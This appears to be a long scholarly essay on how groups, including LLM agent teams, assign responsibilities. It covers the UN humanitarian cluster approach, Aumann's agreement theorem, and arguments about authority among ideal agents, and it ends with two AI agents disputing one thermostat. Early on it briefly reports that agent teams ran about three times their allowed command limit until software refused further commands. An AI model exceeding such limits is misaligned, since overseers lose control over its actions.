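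Agents can also follow the same plan while disagreeing about the current state of the task. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies cases in which an acting agent follows its assigned sub-goal but interprets that state differently from the planner. Coordination can improve when the two state their interpretations and resolve any disagreement, although they may still agree on something false.

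A team can also fill every role in its plan and still leave a responsibility unassigned. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a planner, an executor and a verifier that were allowed to run 20 commands between them. Each had good reasons for every command, but no one was responsible for the total, and the team ran about three times its limit. Showing the agents the running total did not help. The violations stopped when software refused the twenty-first command. The experiment did not test an agent assigned to guard the limit, so it is stronger evidence that the gap exists than that an assignment would close it.

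Agents can coordinate without a shared plan. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents who had never been told that anyone else existed read results that a partner had left in a common store. In test worlds where an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, it went on to read a partner's result in 213 of 215 worlds in one implementation and 280 of 286 in the other. But each agent already had its own task, so this doesn't show that agents can do without a division of work.

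### Leaving the roles open

A defender of shared plans can reply that nobody ever has to assign people to the roles. The three rescuers could adopt the plan "whoever is nearest the boat and able to row does the rowing". They all know where everyone is, so nobody needs to volunteer or appoint anyone. If Anna is nearest but hurts her wrist, the plan already gives the rowing to the next nearest person who can do it.

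But this plan is a conditional assignment. It gives the boat to whoever is nearest and requires the other two to leave it alone. Like any other cue, nearness works only if the rescuers have common knowledge that it decides who takes the boat. And since all three start equally close to the boat, they also need a rule for ties.

System designers often write such rules down. In Kim and colleagues' most efficient protocol, when an agent leaves, the remaining agent with the lowest identifier takes over its tasks. *DRAMA* (2025) gives each task an ordered list of replacement agents. *Representing Communicative Intentions in Collaborative Conversational Agents* argues more generally that collaborators must coordinate in advance about choices they cannot yet make. Language models make contingency plans less often than ordinary plans. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language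 Agents* (2026), 68.7% of a Gemini model's notes contained an ordered plan and 17.9% contained a contingency plan. For a Gemma model, the figures were 32.5% and 3.5%.

Calling an open role a conditional assignment risks making it true by definition that informed agents need assignments. This happens if every way of ending up with one rower counts as an assignment. The claim is informative about these agents only if there are possible cases in which they divide the work without an assignment.

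When one division of the work is best, each agent can work out its own part without anyone assigning it. Similarly, if only the nearest person can reach the swimmer in time, the rule "whoever is nearest rows" assigns nothing, because the general duty already requires that person to row. When several divisions are equally good, the agents may follow a custom that nobody adopted, as when Anna goes in because she happened to go in last time. A conditional rule is an assignment only if the group has adopted it and the facts did not already settle who should act.

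The claim is therefore false for some informed agents. But when the best divisions are tied and no custom or other cue picks one out, a shared plan needs an assignment before its members can rely on it. This conclusion is weaker than Goodin's picture of a community that appoints people, since the three rescuers can adopt the rule themselves.

### What a standing assignment adds

A standing assignment is made before the need arises, so no one has to deliberate when it does. It can name a person, as when the town appoints a lifeguard, or state a condition, as when the rescuers agree in the morning that whoever is nearest the boat will row. In both cases the rescue can start at the first shout. Rescuers who have only a shared goal still have to choose a rower while the swimmers are in the water.

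If one plan were best, perfect reasoners who could deliberate instantly would lose nothing by waiting to choose it. But if several plans are tied for best, a standing assignment breaks the tie early, when a delay or a failed attempt does little harm.

Naming a person has other advantages over stating a condition. Under the "nearest" rule, no one in particular is responsible for the boat until somebody is in trouble, so even if everyone knows that an oar is cracked, it is unclear who should mend it beforehand. The nearest person can also change while people are moving. If Anna and Ben run towards the boat from opposite sides, the lead may pass back and forth between them, and each may keep stopping for the other. The rule can avoid this by fixing when distance is measured, but the problem doesn't arise if Chloe is responsible for the boat for the day.

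Experiments on the value of settling things in advance are only suggestive. In *GenCoord* (2026), agents with simulated bodies send each other commitments about their own work and their partner's. Committing to several steps at a time improved success and reduced the number of decisions. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025) found that in a simulated rescue, a program following fixed rules saved 34 victims, while the best team of language models saved 28.5 on average. But the models were small ones from 2025, and the best of them prioritized urgent cases better than the fixed rules did.

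A standing assignment also depends on its holder still running when the work is due. The coding agents that broke their promises in CooperBench were running at that point. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise to do something later although they may not be running by then and may be unable to restart themselves. While the other agents believe such a promise, they have no reason to do the task themselves, so the promise can leave the task less likely to be done than if no one had made it.

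## The UN cluster approach to humanitarian aid

In 2005, the world's main aid organisations agreed on the cluster approach for wars and natural disasters. They named a lead organisation for each of several areas of relief work, such as health or water, so that they would not have to start from nothing in every emergency. A cluster is a group of organisations that do the same kind of work in the same emergency, and its lead has to make sure the work gets done.

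### Before the clusters

International law gives the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, the job of protecting refugees, including people who flee a war by crossing a border. Before 2005, no agency had the same clear responsibility for internally displaced people, who flee but stay inside their own country. Jan Egeland, then the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, wrote in *Protecting and assisting the internally displaced* that their needs were often the first to "fall between the cracks".

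The agencies knew that displaced people needed help and had a policy of sharing the work. But an article in Forced Migration Review, a magazine about displacement, reports that they still chose for themselves which work to do. The UN's coordinators in each country often could not find a reliable agency for an important sector, such as managing camps or providing emergency shelter.

Poor information also left gaps. Another article in Forced Migration Review describes how each agency used to count displaced people only where it worked, or only those its own mandate covered. This led to duplication where many agencies were present and gaps where there were none. People who moved back and forth with the fighting could be counted twice.

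After the Indian Ocean tsunami and the crisis in Darfur, Egeland commissioned an independent review of the whole humanitarian system. Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues sent questionnaires to aid organisations and interviewed their staff between February and June 2005. *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni et al., 2005) reported that 68% of the agencies claimed to provide protection, which means defending people's rights and safety. Yet hardly any employed full-time protection officers, apart from the few with a formal mandate for protection. The number of agencies active in protection would therefore have led an outsider to think the job was well covered.

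No organisation was clearly responsible for managing camps, so non-governmental organisations (NGOs) ended up with tasks beyond their competence. In water and sanitation, many agencies could do less than they claimed. The world's relief stores held enough blankets but too few family tents, and because nobody had an overview of the stores, agencies had probably moved goods unnecessarily and at great expense. Naming a lead organisation might improve camp management, but it would not fix the shortage of tents.

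Adinolfi and colleagues recommended lead organisations for the whole humanitarian system. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement already had its own. Under the Movement's agreement, the International Committee of the Red Cross leads in armed conflicts. In natural disasters, the national society of the affected country leads, or the international federation does if the national society cannot cope. The assignment depends on the type of emergency, and for natural disasters it includes a substitute.

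### A lead for each sector

Members of the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum for UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and networks of NGOs, agreed on the clusters. The table shows the leads they agreed on in December 2005, as set out in the IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006).

| Area of work | Lead |
|---|---|
| Nutrition | UNICEF, the UN children's fund |
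| Health | World Health Organization |
| Water and sanitation | UNICEF |
| Emergency shelter | UNHCR for people displaced by conflict; the Red Cross federation after disasters |
| Camp management | UNHCR for people displaced by conflict; the International Organization for Migration after disasters |
| Protection | UNHCR for people displaced by conflict; otherwise UNHCR, UNICEF or the UN human rights office |
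| Early recovery | UN Development Programme |
| Logistics | World Food Programme |
| Emergency telecommunications | OCHA (the UN's humanitarian coordination office), UNICEF and the World Food Programme |

The IASC left food, agriculture, education and refugees off the list of clusters because it thought it was already clear who led them. Under the entry for protection, three agencies still have to agree after a disaster on which of them will lead.

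When a large new emergency begins, the system works roughly like this:

1. The Humanitarian Coordinator, the UN's senior aid official in the country, consults the organisations there and proposes leads, if possible within 24 hours. These need not be the global leads if another organisation is better placed.
2. The Emergency Relief Coordinator consults the global leads, makes sure that everyone agrees, and has the decision announced to aid organisations and donors.
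3. Each lead brings together the organisations in its sector, including local ones, and works with the government.
4. The cluster finds out what people need and who is already providing it, and plans how to cover the rest.
5. The lead tries to get someone to fill any remaining gaps, and reports to the Humanitarian Coordinator on the sector as a whole.

The lead does not have to do all the work, and other organisations can do it too. Dozens of them can run clinics in one country without getting in each other's way, provided that they do not all choose the same town. A lifeguard's role is different, because everyone else is expected to leave rescues to the lifeguard. The lead's task is closer to a responsibility as Goodin described it in 1995, which is to see to it that something happens, whoever does it.

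A cluster lead also cannot give orders. The IASC accepts that some organisations will not agree to report to a lead. The International Committee of the Red Cross stayed out of the clusters, though it said it would continue to coordinate with the UN.

### Provider of last resort

If nobody else fills a gap, the lead may have to. The IASC calls this being the "provider of last resort" and explained it more fully in its 2008 *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'*.

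Suppose displaced people in a remote valley have no clean water. UNICEF, as the lead for water, must first call on all the relevant organisations to help. If none does, UNICEF may have to supply the water itself, depending on how urgent the need is. If it has no money, it does not have to do the work, but it must keep working with the Humanitarian Coordinator and donors to raise the money. If fighting closes the road, it must keep pressing for access and explain to others why the water has not arrived.

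The lead therefore promises to fill a critical gap only where access, security and funding allow. Where they don't, it must still act, but that may only mean asking others for help.

The IASC also specified who is responsible for some gaps. If a camp has no clinic, for example, the back-up duty falls on the health lead, not the camp lead. Organisations that lead a cluster together should define how they divide their responsibilities. The Red Cross federation, which leads on shelter after disasters, calls itself a "convener" and has not agreed to be a provider of last resort, so no organisation has promised to shelter people after an earthquake if other help falls short.

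### What the evaluations found

Two independent evaluations examined the clusters' first years. For *Cluster Approach Evaluation*, Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues (2007) consulted over 400 people and received 334 survey responses. They visited Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, studied Somalia from Nairobi, and examined six sudden emergencies remotely. They did not interview the people receiving aid. For *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report*, Steets, Grünewald and colleagues (2010) studied Chad, Congo and Uganda again, along with Haiti, Myanmar and the occupied Palestinian territory. They scored the clusters on 19 indicators and held group discussions with affected people. They visited Haiti before the January 2010 earthquake, so their findings don't cover the response to it.

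Stoddard and colleagues, and later Steets and colleagues, concluded that the clusters had done somewhat more good than harm. In the 2007 survey, 68% of respondents thought clusters were better at filling gaps than earlier arrangements. Stoddard and colleagues found that most of the gaps closed were small and local, and that much larger ones remained. By 2010, Steets and colleagues found less duplication, and better coverage in some areas of work, including water, nutrition and child protection. They judged that the benefits "slightly" outweighed the costs and shortcomings.

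These judgements rest largely on the opinions of aid workers, many of whom had arrived too recently to remember how aid worked before the clusters. Steets and colleagues had no country without clusters for comparison, though they looked for regions without them. They could not measure the effect on aid recipients. Earlier measurements were also scarce. The IASC's *Interim Self Assessment of Implementation of the Cluster Approach in the Field*, which drew on work in autumn 2006, admits that nobody had set benchmarks for success before the clusters began.

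The back-up duty hardly worked. In 2007, Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which a lead had acted as provider of last resort or been asked to. Leads faced with a large gap asked donors for more money and other organisations for more help, with mixed success. Nobody had decided how severe a need had to be, or how many people it had to affect, before the duty applied. Everyone could therefore know about a gap and who the lead was without knowing whether the lead had to act. Steets and colleagues found that leads still rarely played the role in 2010.

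A lead agency that did badly also faced little penalty. In theory a Humanitarian Coordinator could replace it, but Stoddard and colleagues found no case of this happening. The coordinators had little real authority over the agencies and might have to judge their own agency's performance.

Sometimes a cluster created a gap by drawing its boundaries badly. After the 2005 Pakistan earthquake, the camp management cluster took responsibility only for sites with at least 50 tents and road access. Its plan did not cover people in smaller or more remote settlements.

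Clusters could also duplicate one another's work, or the government's. The health cluster in Somalia had nine different meetings. During the Pakistan floods of 2007, the government asked for a limited number of clusters, but the aid organisations set up at least 11.

The direct cost of the clusters was small. Steets and colleagues report that global appeals raised over $57 million for them, and that coordination cost several million dollars a year in each country. Together this was less than 1% of humanitarian aid, and about 0.6% in Congo. At the Congo rate, coordination pays for itself if it makes the rest of the aid about 0.6% more effective. However, these figures include only the funds that agencies raised for coordination, not the hours that everyone else spent in meetings.

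### The exclusion of local groups

The most serious criticism concerns local organisations. Stoddard and colleagues found that these organisations took part in clusters about as much as in earlier arrangements, and gained no significant new funding or partnerships. In some emergencies, local groups heard about meetings by word of mouth. After the earthquakes in Pakistan and Yogyakarta and the floods in Mozambique, nobody translated the meetings and minutes into the local or national language.

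Three years later, Steets and colleagues were more critical, finding that clusters largely excluded national and local organisations and in several cases weakened them. One reason was that international agencies had set up their own clusters without first finding out what already existed.

Stoddard and colleagues point out that local and national responders do most of the life-saving work in sudden disasters. A cluster that leaves them out is dividing up only the smaller part of that work, and doing so without the people who probably know the area best.

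### Northern Uganda

In northern Uganda, for example, a long rebellion had driven large numbers of people into camps. Before the clusters, UNHCR's operation there served only refugees. When it became cluster lead for protection and camps, it had to look after displaced Ugandans too.

Stoddard and colleagues heard complaints that UNHCR arrived late, and the agency's own evaluation found that the first staff it sent were too junior and stayed too briefly. The protection cluster took up to a year to establish itself and decide on a strategy. But once UNHCR had expanded, its presence made a significant difference. Both the agency and its partners said that this presence would have been much smaller without the clusters.

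The protection cluster also found that organisations were running duplicate programmes in the same region. After discussing this, the organisations agreed that one of them would move to an area that lacked such a programme.

Other benefits had less to do with dividing the work. When floods came in 2007, organisations could respond faster because they already knew whom to contact in each sector. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, stayed independent of the clusters but usually attended their meetings. The clusters' collective influence helped it when it faced expulsion from one district.

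Money caused friction throughout. NGOs complained that UNICEF took too long to pass on funds for water projects. In the clusters' first year, the share of aid going directly to NGOs in Uganda fell by 26% from the year before, although the total amount they received rose. Stoddard and colleagues attribute the fall partly to UN agencies spending more on their own capacity as cluster leads. NGOs therefore had a reason to resent the new division of responsibility even where it worked.

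### When refugees and displaced citizens live together

The clusters' responsibilities were hardest to separate from UNHCR's older responsibility for refugees. In 2006, the IASC left refugees to UNHCR. Its *Cluster Coordination Reference Module* (2012) likewise covers only "non-refugee situations". This division is clear enough when an emergency involves only refugees or only displaced citizens, but it is less clear when the two groups live near each other and use the same wells, as in parts of Chad.

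UNHCR argued that it already had a clear mandate in international law, well-defined accountability, and its own standards for looking after refugees. Others, including some of its own staff, wanted the clusters to coordinate help for refugees too. Stoddard and colleagues thought a separate structure for refugees would probably be unwise in places with both refugees and displaced citizens. The same organisations and supply lines serve both groups, so separating the groups creates an artificial distinction. In Chad, aid workers were already discussing the different standards they applied to refugees, displaced citizens and the local population.

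In a 2014 joint note, UNHCR and OCHA agreed how to divide responsibility in mixed situations. UNHCR remains responsible for refugees, while the Humanitarian Coordinator leads the wider response. The two can agree in each country whether refugees receive services through the clusters or through UNHCR's own arrangements.

More facts about the families in a camp would not have ended this dispute, because everyone could know exactly who was a refugee and still disagree about whether that should determine who coordinates the water supply. But UNHCR also had an institutional interest in keeping its role, so the dispute doesn't show that agents with identical aims would have disagreed.

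### Fewer clusters and less money

Some NGOs doubted from the start that clusters would solve the underlying problems. *What is All this “Cluster” Talk?* (2005), from Talk Back, the newsletter of an international NGO network, asks whether clusters were just a "band-aid" on the symptoms. The people running the system later became more cautious. Stoddard and colleagues recommended creating no further clusters, because each new one made more work for everybody. By 2012, the IASC wanted to set up clusters less automatically, for a limited time, and only where there was an unmet need.

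In 2025, the United States and other donors cut humanitarian aid sharply. That March, Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, launched a "humanitarian reset", which included plans to simplify the clusters. Such cuts especially weaken the back-up duty, because a cluster lead without funds does not have to fill gaps in aid. People are therefore most likely to lose this protection when other organisations are also running out of money and leaving.

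### Assignment, information or money

The clusters gave agencies new responsibilities, had them share information, and raised money, all at the same time. Total humanitarian funding for Congo, Uganda and Somalia also rose by 56% between 2005 and 2006. Stoddard and colleagues think this rise probably had more to do with political events and public attention than with the clusters. The table separates these influences for some of the main examples.

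| What happened | Assignment | Information | Money and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR began protecting displaced citizens in northern Uganda and parts of Somalia | It had become the lead | Agencies already knew of the need | Funding was rising |
| An organisation in northern Uganda moved a duplicate programme | The cluster settled who would move | The cluster discovered the overlap | No obvious role |
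| Water and sanitation improved in several countries | UNICEF had become the lead | Clusters mapped needs and services | UNICEF had been expanding this work since 2003, and funding rose |
| Agencies stopped counting displaced people separately | Clusters promoted a common approach | Agencies agreed on how to count | No obvious role |
| Huge gaps remained in Somalia | Leads were in place | Agencies knew about many gaps | There was too little money and access |

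UNHCR's expansion is the best evidence that assignment itself closed a gap, because the agency had known about displaced people for years and changed what it did after it was given responsibility for them. The evidence for water is weaker, because UNICEF's expansion began two years before the clusters did. Better counting mainly improved information. The gaps in Somalia show how little an assignment can do without money or access.

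Information was evidently useful by itself. Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted no cluster lead's authority, but in most of the places that Stoddard and colleagues examined, they regularly came to cluster meetings, shared what they knew, and sorted out overlaps with the other organizations.

Even the UNHCR example is weak evidence about ideal agents. An aid agency answers to its board and donors, and it may need a formal responsibility before it can justify spending money on a new group of people. Common-interest agents who knew about the displaced Ugandans would need no such justification. They also wouldn't compete for funds, whereas Steets and colleagues found that clusters that influenced funding could descend into "horse-trading" over whose projects to support.

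The duplicate programmes in northern Uganda more closely resemble the problem on the beach. Fully informed organisations would have noticed the overlap without holding a meeting. If one was clearly better suited to the other area, they could have worked out which should go. But if either could have moved equally well, they would still have had to settle which one would move, because if both had left, the original region would have had no programme.

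## Whether fully informed agents would still disagree

Better information would not have ended UNHCR's dispute with its critics over who should coordinate aid to refugees. The bathers on the beach have no such disputes because they all rank outcomes the same way. The same will be true of all fully informed agents if full knowledge makes everyone agree about what helps. Otherwise, they may need a way to settle disputes as well as ties between equally good options.

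### Disagreement about facts

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for everything, cannot knowingly disagree about a matter of fact. Each person learns something privately and arrives at a new probability, called a posterior. If their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if the two people learned quite different things.

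Suppose Anna and Ben think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and Anna gets heads while Ben gets tails. Anna now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and Ben puts it at 1/3. Once they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, agreement takes longer, because a figure of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail. But Aumann shows that if they keep revising and announcing their figures, the figures will eventually match.

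To prove this, let P be everything that is common knowledge between them. P covers several situations that Anna could tell apart, and she gives the event the same probability, q₁, in each of them, since otherwise her opinion would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is an average over those situations, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for Ben shows that it is q₂. Anna and Ben started with the same prior, so these probabilities are the same, and q₁ = q₂.

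Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and an event happens in states 1 and 4. Anna can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben can tell only whether it is state 4. If it is state 1, Anna gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But Ben thinks it could be state 3, in which case Anna would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. The figures are therefore not common knowledge, and the disagreement can last.

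The condition that agents share priors is also strong. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people can assign different probabilities only because they have different information. Aumann admits that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, which counts against Harsanyi's view, though they may suspect each other of bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) finds further hidden assumptions in the proof, such as common knowledge of what the shared prior is.

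The theorem hardly matters for agents who know every fact, because they have no private information to exchange. If they know everything about the present but not the future, their priors still matter. Two lifeguards with different priors could have the same weather data and still disagree about whether a storm will arrive before the boat gets back.

### Disagreement about what matters

Aumann's theorem covers the probability that something will happen, not how much it would matter. Suppose a town can afford either a second lifeguard or free swimming lessons. Everybody knows that the lifeguard would save one elderly visitor a year and that the lessons would give two hundred children a skill they would enjoy all their lives. Anna prefers the lifeguard and Ben prefers the lessons. They have no evidence left to share, so telling each other their opinions will not make them agree.

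It may also be impossible to rank the two options, even for one person. This is different from a tie, because if the lifeguard and the lessons were equally good, one extra lesson per child would make the lessons better. If Anna still can't say which is better after the extra lesson is added, the original options were not tied, and perhaps neither was better than the other.

Philosophers dispute whether some options cannot be ranked, even as equals, but if such options exist, the need for coordination is much less unusual. A slight difference in swimming speed could break an exact tie. Options that cannot be ranked stay that way after a small improvement to one of them, so informed agents might face them often. Even if the whole town agreed that the options could not be ranked, it would still have to choose one.

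### Authority among the wise and good

Natural law theory, which derives law from what practical reason requires, has long left room for choice. Thomas Aquinas held that some laws follow from general moral principles, while others come from choosing among several reasonable ways to apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* explains that he called this second process *determinatio* and that governments normally carry it out.

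Simon (1951), in *Philosophy of Democratic Government*, asks whether a society of entirely clever and virtuous people would need authority. He argues that people can act together only if they all reach the same judgement or agree to follow one judgement, whatever each would have preferred. He calls this second arrangement "authority", whether the judgement comes from a leader or a majority vote.

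Simon once thought that even perfect people could not be relied on to agree, because nobody can prove that a practical decision is right. The philosopher Jacques Maritain objected that perfectly intelligent, informed and virtuous people in the same circumstances would reach the same decision, since their virtue would incline them all the same way. Simon accepted this for cases where only one course of action serves the common good. When several would serve it, as with driving on the left or the right, he thought people could agree only by luck.

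An anarchist can reply that several options seem equally suitable only because we know too little about them. Simon answers that knowledge widens choice, as wealth and health do. He gives the example of a family deciding whether to spend the summer at home, in the hills or by the sea. A poor family has to stay at home and a sick one may have to leave, but a rich and healthy family can do any of the three. Knowledge rules out plans that would have failed, but it also reveals more plans that would work, so Simon thinks an enlightened society would need authority "more than ever".

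The legal philosopher John Finnis similarly argues that a group may need more authority the more able and committed its members are. Such members keep looking for better ways to achieve the group's purpose and are likely to find several reasonable ones, and the group has to pick one before it can act.

Simon and Finnis both count options that are good enough. Agents who want only the best result will drop every other option, so a new option that is better than the rest may leave them with less choice than before. Knowledge therefore increases their need for authority only when the new options are exactly as good as the old ones or cannot be ranked against them. Because a whole society has many different goods to weigh, it may face options that cannot be ranked, which makes the argument plausible there but less plausible for a rescue.

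Authority in this sense can exist without a ruler. Simon says that neither side of the road is better *before* drivers have formed habits, which implies that habit can settle which side to use. Finnis describes how a custom can become an authoritative rule even though nobody had the authority to make it.

Simon's second argument is closer to Goodin's special duties. He thinks good people should look after different parts of the common good, even when this sets them against each other. Aquinas's example is a judge who rightly wants a thief put to death and the thief's wife, who rightly wants him to live. Simon adds an army officer who holds his position and lets the high command decide whether it is worth holding, and a Latin teacher who fights for Latin while the school as a whole weighs it against mathematics. Simon thinks a teacher who kept weighing the two subjects himself would teach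 Latin half-heartedly.

Simon says this has nothing to do with human deficiencies, but his examples suggest otherwise. An officer who knew everything the high command knew could judge for himself whether to retreat. An ideal teacher could know exactly how much Latin mattered and still teach it with full energy.

### Kavka's angels

James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka (1995) disagrees in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*. He defines a government as a body that claims the sole right to use force and has enough power to back up the claim. His angels have perfect motives but otherwise human minds. The table sorts his main arguments by whether they would still apply to people who knew all the facts.

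| Argument | Would it survive full knowledge of the facts? |
|---|---|
| Moral questions are hard to judge, so honest people reach different answers | Only where the difficulty is not about facts |
| People's wishes affect which evidence they look for | No |
| People apply the same principle differently to a particular case | Sometimes |
| People disagree about how far a principle extends or what a moral term means | Yes, unless moral truths are among the facts |
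| Nobody can be sure that others will keep to a compromise | Not if they can also predict one another |
| Angels who refuse to compromise do better, and others copy them | Yes, if their values differ |
| Angels will not always obey an arbitrator | Yes, if their values differ |

The third argument resembles one of Kant's, who held that even "good and right-loving" people need a common judge. Koltonski (2021), in *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, defends this claim by comparing law to baseball. Honest players can disagree about whether a move was legal, and a player who acts on her own view decides the matter for everyone. David Enoch objects that such a player acts on her view because she thinks it is correct, not because it is hers. Koltonski replies that she still claims an authority she denies to the others. But if the rules determine whether the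 move was legal, players who knew everything would know the answer and would not need an umpire.

Koltonski also discusses an example from Thomas Sinclair in which the disagreement is harder to remove. Suppose the law gives Anna the clamshells on the beach and Ben the clamshells in the sea, and the waves keep moving one shell back and forth. Both can know where the shell is at every moment, and the law may still not settle whose it is. They would not quarrel over the shell if they wanted only the best overall result, but they might still have to settle who picks it up.

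Kavka's argument about refusing to compromise draws on evolutionary biology. Made-up scores can illustrate it, with each angel's success measured by his own moral standards. If two angels compromise, each gets 3. If one insists on his own terms and the other gives way, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both insist, the dispute drags on and each gets 1. An angel scores higher by insisting, whatever the other does, so angels who copy the most successful will learn to insist and all end up with 1 instead of 3.

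This result holds only if a lasting dispute is better than giving way. If a lasting dispute is worth −1 instead of 1, insisting spreads only until two-thirds of the angels do it, because after that the compromisers do better. Kavka also considers "avengers", who hold a grudge against those who refused to compromise with them. He concedes that avengers could come to dominate instead, and that the population might switch back and forth over a very long time.

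Kavka argues that the angels cannot rely on a promise to obey an arbitrator, because some of them will value other things more than agreement or promise-keeping. Those angels will either refuse to promise or break the promise when something more important to them is at stake. If someone forces them to keep it, the angels already have what amounts to a government.

These last two arguments do not depend on ignorance, but they require agents who want different things, because agents with common interests have no conflicting demands. The example of Kavka's angels is therefore a reason to have someone settle disputes about values, which is a different problem from choosing between two equally good rescuers.

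### Law as planning

Scott Shapiro's case for settled plans does not assume that good people would fight. His *Legality* (2011) describes legal systems as sophisticated tools for making and applying plans. According to a review in Berfrois, he holds that a community is in the "circumstances of legality" when it has many serious moral problems whose solutions are complex, contentious or arbitrary. A community can meet these conditions even if no one in it is wicked.

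Complex problems would become easy for people who knew everything and could reason without limit. Contentious problems would disappear if they were about facts, but perhaps not if they were about values. Arbitrary problems would remain. For fully informed people who share the same values, Shapiro's argument therefore supports settled plans mainly for arbitrary choices, though whether those plans need to be laws is a separate question.

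### The ideal anarchists' reply

Ideal anarchists accept that good people can disagree but deny that they would need a state. Jacob Levy, for example, points out that a society in which everybody complied with justice would have no crime, and so no need for a state to control violence. Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman defend the position at length in *Why not anarchism?*

Brennan and Freiman imagine a camping trip with nobody in charge. Some of the campers' rules are customs that spread because people copied what worked. The campers decide other rules by discussion, and when time is short, a few of them propose rules and the rest accept the useful ones. For disputes between good people, Brennan and Freiman recommend private arbitration, which baseball players and their teams already use to settle salaries.

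Brennan and Freiman also answer John Rawls's worry that good people may contribute to a common project only if they are sure others will too. An organiser could ask a thousand people for $100 each and promise that if too few pay, those who did will get a refund plus $10. Anyone who expects the project to fail then has a reason to pay, and so does anyone who thinks their own payment might make it succeed. Brennan and Freiman admit that this works less smoothly for very large projects, but they think people who are just would not want to take advantage of others anyway.

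Against Kavka, they argue that angels who refuse every compromise do not seem morally perfect. A state might also make matters worse, because such angels would fight to control it. Angels who would accept losing an election could also accept losing an arbitration. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* adds that Kavka has to imagine a very unusual situation, in which it is permissible for the angels to fight instead of agreeing on a peaceful procedure, and also permissible for others to create a state to stop them.

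This is convincing for most disputes, such as those over salaries or noise. It is less convincing when an angel sincerely believes that a compromise would allow a grave wrong, because refusing is then not obviously a moral failing.

The anarchists' campers also have to give up always acting on their own judgement. Gaus (2016) argues that people who always acted on their own conscientious judgements about justice could not achieve real justice, and that they must be prepared to depart from those judgements. A camper does this when she accepts an arbitrator's ruling that she thinks is mistaken. She is then obeying an authority in Simon's sense, even though nobody forces her to.

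The anarchists reject coercion, but their own solutions assign responsibilities. The arbitrator is responsible for deciding, and the organiser for holding the money and returning it if the project fails. Brennan and Freiman also say that someone always helps when a camper is in need, but the campers' goodness does not determine who helps. A society without a state could still have lifeguards, because a lifeguard needs no power to punish anybody.

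### If knowledge brought agreement on values

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist may therefore expect fully informed people to know the moral truths and so agree on values. Maritain's claim about perfect people is similar, though he relied on their virtue as well as their knowledge.

Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, considers moral diversity a basic feature of morality rather than a result of faulty reasoning, and a resource that helps free societies discover better ways of living. This is a good reason for real societies to value disagreement, but it doesn't show that people who knew all the moral truths would still disagree, since they would have nothing left to discover.

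If the realists are right, fully informed people who also wanted to do what was right would not fight over values, and Kavka's arguments about compromise and arbitration would not apply to them. The town would know how the lifeguard and the lessons compared in value. But if they were equally good, or neither could be ranked above the other, knowing this would not tell the town which to pay for. Anna and Ben are in the same position, although they already agree on every value that bears on the rescue.

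If the realists are wrong, informed agents may also have to settle whose values prevail when they disagree. AI agents that act for different people would then need rules for deciding this.

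## Boundaries between AI agents that disagree about what would help

Ruth is 84, has a weak heart and lives alone in a flat where two AI agents can control the heating. The energy agent acts for her housing association, which heats forty flats out of a fixed winter budget. The health agent acts for her clinic. On a cold January evening, the health agent wants to keep the flat at 21 degrees overnight, because cold strains Ruth's heart. The energy agent wants 17, because heating all the flats to 21 would use up the budget before winter ends.

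If both agents can set the thermostat and no rule determines whose setting stands, they may spend the night undoing each other's changes, much as coding agents overwrite each other's work. Talking will help if one of them is missing a fact, such as that Ruth is staying with her son this week. But the clinic and the association may know all the same facts and still disagree about how to weigh Ruth's heart health against her neighbours being cold in March.

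### Four rules for one thermostat

One option is to give each agent a jurisdiction, an area in which its decision stands even when other agents disagree. The health agent manages Ruth's medicines, and the energy agent chooses the electricity tariff. This is quick, but each agent has little reason to consider harmful effects outside its own area. It also fails for the thermostat, which affects both energy and health. Both agents can claim it, which leaves their disagreement unresolved. If the boiler breaks, each can leave the repair to the other. Dividing up particular decisions instead of whole subjects helps. For example, the health agent could pick the temperature and the energy agent could decide when to run the boiler to reach it. But someone has to list these decisions in advance, and will probably leave something out.

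A fixed order of priority handles overlaps better. If health comes before energy, the flat stays at 21 degrees, and both agents can work this out immediately. The drawback is that the smallest health benefit outweighs any saving, so the health agent could insist on 23 degrees for an improvement too small to measure. The rule also encourages everyone to present their concerns as health concerns. The energy agent can do this truthfully, since an empty budget in March would endanger the other residents. Both agents are then citing health, so the order of priority doesn't settle the dispute. Both agents also need to follow the same order, and the two crews over Überlingen didn't.

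If each agent has a veto, the thermostat changes only when both agree. Because they disagree, it stays where it was, and whoever chose the starting temperature has in effect settled the dispute. If the installer left it at 17, the energy agent can keep it there by refusing every change.

A veto protects against rash changes. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful change, both will approve it only 0.25% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a helpful change, at least one will reject it 9.75% of the time. This trade-off makes sense for changes that are hard to reverse, such as removing the boiler, but not for tonight's temperature, because doing nothing could also harm Ruth.

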